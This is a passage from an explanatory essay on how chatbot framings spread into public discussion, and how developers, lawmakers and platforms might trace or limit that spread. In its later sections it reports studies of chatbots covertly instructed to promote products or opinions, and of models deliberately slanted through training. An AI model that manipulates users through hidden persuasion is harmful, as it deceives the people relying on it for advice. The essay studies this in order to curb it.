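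Convergence on an attractor can also hide whether two versions have a common ancestor. Scholars work out which medieval manuscript was copied from which by looking for shared mistakes, since two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd error independently. The same method could sometimes work for text from language models, though most framings contain no mistake to trace. In the library article, Gemini mistakenly attributed a 40% overrun on an old parks project to the new renovation. Residents who complain about a 40% overrun at the libraries probably got the figure from that retelling or one like it, even if every other word is theirs.

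### A test for framings

The method that linked "delve" to ChatGPT could be adapted to framings. Researchers would first find out how language models typically present an issue such as road charges. They would ask several models the same neutral question many times, in many wordings, and have people sort the answers by their main framing without knowing where each came from. For models that companies have withdrawn, researchers would have to use public collections of real chats instead.

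Next they would score how distinctive each framing is. They could adapt the GPT score for words to compare the share of answers that mainly use a framing with the share of human texts that did so before November 2022. If the queue framing is the main one in 60% of the answers and 5% of the older human texts, it scores 3.35, which means the language models' odds of mainly using it are about 28 times as high as human writers' odds. They would need to score only the main framing, because a long chatbot answer may mention five framings where a letter has room for one, which would make every framing look typical of chatbots.

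The last step is to look for a break in human use after the release, ideally in unscripted speech, where pasted text isn't a problem. The right measure is the share of discussions of road charges that use the framing, not the number of times it appears, because every framing of road charges must have become more common in January 2025, when New York began charging drivers to enter lower Manhattan. Synthetic control would then work as it did for "delve", with other framings instead of other words as the comparison.

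The break would probably appear as a gradual rise rather than a jump. In the mathematical model at the start, a neutral framing with 1% of the supply climbs from zero to only about 8% after ten rounds. To detect a rise from 5% to 8% of discussions, researchers would need about 1,100 discussions from before the release and as many from after it. A national debate could supply that many, but a debate over one city's road charge might not.

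The most serious confounder is that language models learned their framings from people. Suppose economists made the queue framing fashionable in 2021. A language model trained on that year's text would use it often, and people would go on using it more each year. The framing would have a high score and a rising curve, even though the model did not cause the rise. As with single words, synthetic control would only partly correct for this. Chatbots that search the web make the problem worse, because they can pick up a framing from last week's newspapers.

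The curve could also bend for other reasons. A politician may adopt the framing, people may arrive at it independently because it is an attractor, or AI-written posts may be counted as human ones. A single framing would therefore prove little. The evidence would be stronger if, across fifty issues, the framings with the highest scores gained the most, and if some of them declined after a new version of the language model stopped using them.

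A chatbot's developer could test whether a framing spread from its model better than any outside researcher could. It could pick two equally fair framings, have the chatbot lead with one in a randomly chosen half of a country's cities and with the other in the rest, and then count how often each appears in local letters and council meetings. Because the cities were chosen at random, a difference between the two groups larger than chance would explain could be attributed to the chatbot, rather than to the chatbot repeating what people there already said. This would be an experiment on public opinion, so the developer would need a much better justification than curiosity, and probably people's consent.

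### Marking and labelling laws in December 2026

The European Union, China and California all have laws in force on marking AI content. The laws differ in whom they bind and whether they cover text.

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide chatbots must let people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated. Organisations that use AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes and any AI text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Lawmakers delayed only the marking duty, and only for systems already on the market, but since 2 December it has applied to those too. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower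 for smaller firms.

A voluntary code tells companies how to comply. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as adequate. The code requires watermarks only in free-form text of more than 200 tokens (*EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, 2026), or roughly 150 words (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, 2026). Signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, which would spare the council officer from trying each company's detector in turn. According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek and xAI, the developer of Grok, were not on the list. They must still comply with the law if they offer their chatbots in the EU, but they have to show this another way.

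Several of the routes by which framings spread fall outside these duties:

- Someone who uses a chatbot for purely personal purposes has no duty to label anything, so the commuter can paste the chatbot's paragraphs into a post without a word about their origin.
- The European Commission lists auto-completion among the tools that need not announce themselves as AI. Since a suggested half-sentence is also too short for the code's watermark, a slanted writing assistant like the one in the study by Jakesch and colleagues could escape both duties.
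- Text that passes only from machine to machine needs no mark. In a chain of language models, the duty begins with the version that people read.
- A newspaper can publish an AI-written explainer without a label if a person has properly reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The code doesn't require the paper to record each review.

Social media platforms that merely host a post have no duty under Article 50 either, although the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks. All of this is the Commission's interpretation of the law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one.

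China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover AI companies, platforms and users. Companies that offer AI services to the public must put visible labels on text from chatbots and writing tools and on realistic images, audio and video. They must also add a hidden label to each file's metadata. Platforms must check for hidden labels and warn readers about posts that are or may be AI-generated. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A user can ask a company for text without a visible label, but the company must then explain that the user becomes responsible for labelling it, and keep a log for at least six months.

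California's AI Transparency Act was due to start in January 2026, but the legislature delayed it to 2 August 2026. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg confirms that the state's rules took effect in the same week as Europe's. The Act requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio those systems create, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms will have to show people the provenance records attached to files and may not knowingly remove them. The Act doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't apply to the chatbot's answer about the road charge.

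None of the duties under the three laws applies once a person retells what a chatbot wrote. China's law comes closest to covering a retelling, because the commuter would have to declare the chatbot's paragraphs when posting them. But if the commuter makes the same point in new words, there is no AI-generated content to declare.

### One message or a whole population

Some of these tools can help with a single letter, and others only with the habits of thousands of people.

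| Tool | Can it trace one message? | Can it trace a trend in a population? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Yes, if the file still has it | No, because too many files lose theirs |
| Watermark | Yes, for a long passage with light editing | Partly, as a minimum count of one company's text |
| Grouping of claims | Only by finding earlier versions, which the writer may never have seen | Yes, for when and where a claim became common, but not why |
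| Test for framings | No | Yes, with the confounders above |

If the dozen letters about queues are long and their writers pasted them from Claude, a watermark check could show that Claude wrote them. If the writers used their own words, the officer could at most learn that use of the queue framing has grown more than expected since chatbots arrived, but not which of the twelve got the framing from a chatbot.

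None of the tools can trace the remark at lunch. The best evidence would be the commuter's chat history, which shows what the chatbot wrote and on what day. But the commuter might still have read the same thing in a newspaper the week before. Asking the commuter is even less reliable, since people easily mistake a chatbot's idea for their own.

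## Ways to limit the spread

A developer or platform can slow the spread of a framing without knowing who started it. A developer can make its language model use the framing less often. Labels and warnings can change how much weight people give to what the model writes. A competing framing can make the original less appealing, and a delay before reposting can make people less likely to pass it on.

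### Comparing the measures in the mathematical model

The table uses illustrative numbers to show how each kind of change affects two invented framings. People lose 5% of copies of either framing. The neutral framing stands at 29% because a language model supplies 1% of all messages and people give each of those messages twice the weight of one from a person. The appealing framing ($s = 0.10$) has settled at 45% after its language model stopped supplying it.

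| Change | Neutral framing, now at 29% | Appealing framing, now at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the supply | 17% | No change |
| Halve the language model's prestige weight | 17% | No change |
| Double the loss per retelling, from 5% to 10% | 17% | Falls to zero |
| Lower the appeal $s$ by 0.05 | 18% | Falls to zero |
| End the supply | Falls to zero | No change |

The first three changes bring the neutral framing to the same final share, roughly $h/(h+m)$, because that share depends only on the ratio between the language model's share of copying and the loss. Doubling the loss gets the framing halfway to its new level in five or six rounds, compared with about 11 for the other two changes. The appealing framing declines more slowly after the loss doubles, taking about 17 rounds to halve and roughly 90 to reach 5%.

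Raising the loss is also the least selective measure. When people lose 5% of copies, a rare framing can spread if $s$ is above about 0.05. When they lose 10%, $s$ must be above 0.11. Doubling the loss removes every framing with $s$ between those values, whether or not it is true. A good explanation of why antibiotics don't cure colds would disappear along with an equally catchy false claim.

### What developers test and change

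OpenAI's newer language models stopped overusing "delve", so developers can make a model use a particular word less. One-sided framing is harder to measure. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that two Claude models scored 95% and 96% on its test of political even-handedness, in which a model does badly if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Anthropic reported 99% for newer models in October, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The site, which is machine-run, also ran a small test in which two Claude models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs of requests.

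OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics from five political angles each. GPT-5 graded the answers for five kinds of bias, such as covering one side more fully. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, though the grader was itself a GPT-5 model. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, but most answers have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 200 is political, 0.01% of all answers would be 2% of the political ones.

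How politically even-handed a language model appears depends heavily on the test. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's public test but only 38% on their own test of rhetoric. A model can help both sides equally and still write more caveats for one of them. The order of the facts also matters. "The charge cost commuters money, but it cut traffic" leaves a better impression of the charge than "The charge cut traffic, but it cost commuters money".

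*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a third kind of test, run by the Washington Post. According to AInauten's summary under the same title, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, which were limited to 30 words. Such a short limit can make a balanced model look one-sided, but remarks in casual conversation are often just as short.

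Phan and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen3-14B, to be more consistent. On some training questions, a judge model compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and gave the highest reward to answers midway between them. Evasive answers received little reward. On other questions, the model was rewarded for helping whichever side was asking. After about 1,000 training questions, its score for balanced rhetoric rose from 21% to 62%, and its helpfulness score from 52% to 95%. Both were higher than those of any leading model they tested.

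Instructions seem to work less well than training. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, the models' rhetoric became more balanced, but their helpfulness fell by about as much. Röttger and colleagues told writing assistants to preserve the writer's position, but this did not reliably make the assistants exaggerate less. However, Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which a small change to the prompt led many language models to give more neutral answers, which more users trusted.

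That extra trust could undo some of the benefit. In the mathematical model, if a developer halves the supply of a framing but doubles the weight of its language model's messages, the framing stays almost as common as before.

Most of these tests also use a fresh chat in English about American politics. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) instead had 160 Americans ask questions through their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms, with memory of their past chats on and off. Memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small and preliminary result. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, and ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in just two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

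*Clash of Languages* (2026) found that neutrality also varies with the language of the question. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), all seven language models treated legally equivalent cases differently depending on which countries were involved.

These tests might not detect the queue framing of the road charge. If a chatbot explains the charge to both drivers and cyclists as a price for queueing, with the same tone and depth, it is consistent, but millions of people still get the same framing. To detect this uniformity, developers would have to ask one neutral question many times and count how often each framing comes first.

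### Several framings instead of one

A language model can present two views even in a 30-word answer. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in more than 90% of its answers in a Washington Post test, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 57%.

Nobody has measured which framing people repeat after reading an answer that gives several. They probably repeat the one that works best as a remark, so if everyone sees the same three framings, the same one could become the most common everywhere. A developer could keep all three but randomly vary which comes first. If people copied only the leading framing, and the chatbot led with the neutral framing half of the time, that framing would fall from 29% to about 14%. This is lower than the 17% from halving the supply, because the chatbot's other answers would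 now compete with it. With three neutral framings in rotation, each would settle at about 10%.

Balanced answers can still change opinions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) studied voice conversations with about 600 people. An AI meant to be non-directive shifted opinions by 0.37 on the study's scale, and one of the two versions that took a side shifted them by 0.38 in the opposite direction. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a neutral language model moved extreme opinions towards the middle of a group, while a personalised one had the strongest effect. But the participants in that study were also language models, so it is weak evidence about human discussions.

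Offering several framings can mislead readers when the evidence strongly favours one side. People can reasonably disagree about whether a road charge is fair, for example, but there may be only one defensible answer to whether it reduced traffic last year. A developer would therefore have to separate disputes about values from disputes about facts, which often occur in the same question.

### Summaries that keep sources and doubts

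In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains of summaries, about half of the hedges and attributed claims disappeared at each early step. At that rate, about 13% would survive three summaries. If an instruction preserved 90% at each step, 73% would survive.

The instruction would have to apply from the first summary. When Ghafouri and Ferrara asked Gemini to prepare the final text for a human reader, the average number of surviving facts rose only from 8.7 to 8.8. The model had only the shortened text, so it could not restore what earlier steps had deleted. If a summary linked to the original, the next language model or a reader could go back to it.

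They did not test a remedy, although a more restrictive instruction did reduce distortion in the study of repeated translation.

Better summaries would not necessarily slow the spread of a framing. If the library article kept Councilman Tran's name, readers could better judge the prediction of an overspend. But a summary that keeps more of the text is also more likely to keep the framing, so more people might hear about the overspend, and more of them would know who predicted it. This would be a good result if the aim is to help people judge a claim, even though it would look like a failure if measured by how far the claim spread. Improving summaries also avoids having to decide which claims deserve to spread.

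### Warning people before a conversation

Just labeling a message as AI-generated barely reduces its influence, and warnings about slanted writing assistants failed. A warning before a conversation with a persuasive chatbot worked much better in two experiments by Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They asked 3,208 Americans to talk with a language model that tried to change their minds about housing policy (GPT-4.1, in the first experiment) or one of 15 political questions (Grok 4.5, in the second).

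Some participants first read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident, can be prompted to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. This reduced the change in their opinions by 48% (95% interval from 37% to 60%), or about two points on a 100-point scale.

The warning may have removed more than half of the actual persuasion. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, and because the chatbot usually argued against their starting position, this shift would have looked like persuasion. A warning could not have reduced that part of the change.

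If halving persuasion also halved copying, the warning would reduce the neutral framing from 29% to about 17%, or to about 23% if it reached only half the users. But the experiments measured opinions right after one conversation. People might stop reading a warning that appeared every day, and the commuter's friend would never see it.

The chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade people, but in ordinary use the same warning would appear above honest and helpful answers. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI (trust fell by 0.8 points out of 100, with an interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7). But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether it weakens useful persuasion, such as the conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories. *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions* (2025) cites research on ordinary misinformation in which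 prominent measures reduced false beliefs but also increased scepticism.

Warning people about a framing can also spread it. If a news story about an appealing but rare framing raises its share from 1% to 5%, the framing gets halfway to its final level in about 47 rounds of the mathematical model instead of 86. Corrections may not undo this, because people often keep drawing conclusions from a claim after learning that it is false.

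A warning may not need to repeat the message to be effective. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which position the chatbot would argue for. This specific warning did not work detectably better than the general one (reductions of 3.5 and 3.2 points).

Inoculation goes further than a warning by showing people weakened examples of manipulative techniques in advance. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes using it to prepare people for AI. The paper describes a field experiment that showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos on techniques such as scapegoating and false choices between two options. The experiment concerned manipulation in general, not messages written by AI.

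*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) points out that inoculation requires teachers to anticipate the manipulation technique, and that the lesson often does not carry over well to other subjects. A calm chatbot answer that leaves out one side uses neither scapegoating nor an obvious false choice, so someone trained to spot those might trust it more. In the same paper, talking to an AI reduced people's false beliefs but did not give them a lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones.

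### Questions and delays before sharing

People sometimes share false claims because they are not thinking about accuracy. An accuracy prompt is meant to make them consider it before they share. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes the usual method, in which people rate the accuracy of an unrelated headline, or say how much accuracy matters to them, before deciding what to share. In earlier research with political news, this reduced sharing of false headlines relative to true ones, which makes it more selective than a measure that makes everything harder to share.

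*Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025) finds the evidence for accuracy prompts convincing, citing several survey experiments and a field study on Facebook and Twitter. The studies covered ordinary online misinformation. The prompts might work equally well on false claims from a chatbot, since people sharing a post often cannot tell who wrote it, but this still needs testing.

Prompts to think about accuracy would probably do little against a framing that is accurate but selective. Someone about to share a joke about traffic, for example, would not delete it after thinking about accuracy. It would be more relevant to ask, "What would someone on the other side say about this?", but that could also discourage people from sharing good arguments.

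Friction means making an action slightly slower or harder, for example by adding a message before someone can repost. *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) studied a related kind of nudge, using posts that it did not present as AI-written. On average, 6.8% of participants said they would share a given post about gender conflict, and 14.9% said they would share a given post about conflict between generations. Sharing rates this low make the effect of a nudge hard to measure. In the mathematical model, a prompt that stopped even a fifth of retellings would raise the loss far above 5%. But the prompt could only act on posts, so the loss would be much smaller for a framing that people also repeat in conversation.

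Changing which sources people rely on seems harder than changing a single decision to share. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* describes a field experiment in which people used NewsGuard, a browser extension that rates news sites, for several weeks. Their use of unreliable sites did not change overall. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports a field experiment in which nudging people who followed misinformation accounts also failed to change whom they followed. If the same is true of chatbots, telling users that one is unreliable may make them doubt an answer without making them switch to another chatbot.

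### Manipulation, hidden instructions and viewpoint

To slow particular framings, someone has to choose which ones, and the people with the power to choose have political interests. Donald Trump signed an executive order saying that chatbots must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", which Schaul reports made Democrats fear a tilt to the right. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its work on neutrality as the administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* calls political pressure on chatbot companies alarming, but finds that only one of seven chatbots, Grok, had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted.

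Even a sincere attempt at neutrality needs a reference point. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on about 148,000 texts that six language models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Most of the models usually took positions near the middle of Swedish politics. The exception was Grok, whose owner, Elon Musk, has said he wants it closer to his own views. The Swedish middle may be well to the left of the American one, which could help explain why the Washington Post found so many left-leaning answers.

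A more defensible approach is to restrict how a chatbot persuades without restricting the views it expresses. For example, a rule could forbid a company from secretly instructing its chatbot to promote an opinion, a candidate or a product. The rule would apply equally to the covert chatbots that argued for and against basic income. An auditor could enforce it by reading the instructions, without deciding which side is right.

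The case for restricting hidden instructions to chatbots is clearest in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of participants chose a sponsored product when a chatbot had instructions to promote it. The figure was 27% when the chatbot only listed sponsored products first, and 22% with an ordinary search page. Labels like those in online shops did not seem to be enough to help people notice the persuasion. This favours banning or limiting the hidden instructions over just labelling the results, at least for chatbots that people consult as advisers.

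A developer can also slant a language model by training a preference into it, which leaves no hidden instruction for an auditor to find. Auditors would then have to judge the model's answers, and manipulation is hard to distinguish from ordinary framing. Phan and colleagues' list of manipulative techniques includes selective presentation and emphasis, but every framing selects some aspects of an issue and leaves out others.

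Phan and colleagues define bias as applying different standards to comparable subjects. By this test, a language model can criticise Christianity harshly without being biased, as long as it criticises other religions equally harshly. People can use the test without agreeing about religion, but somebody still has to decide which subjects are comparable. The researchers pair socialism with capitalism and Obama with Reagan. If the evidence against one member of a pair is stronger, treating them alike would itself be a distortion.

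The midpoint between left and right is not always what most people would agree on. Developers could instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that studies an issue and makes recommendations. An assembly would have more legitimacy than a company's staff, but it would have to consider thousands of issues, and one version of the proposal uses language models to simulate the citizens.

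Restricting manipulation would also miss the most ordinary case, in which a chatbot answers honestly, with no hidden instructions, but gives the queue framing to everyone who asks about the road charge. Varying which framing comes first seems a better remedy for this than suppressing one. The developer would still have to decide which framings are reasonable enough to include, but not which one is right.
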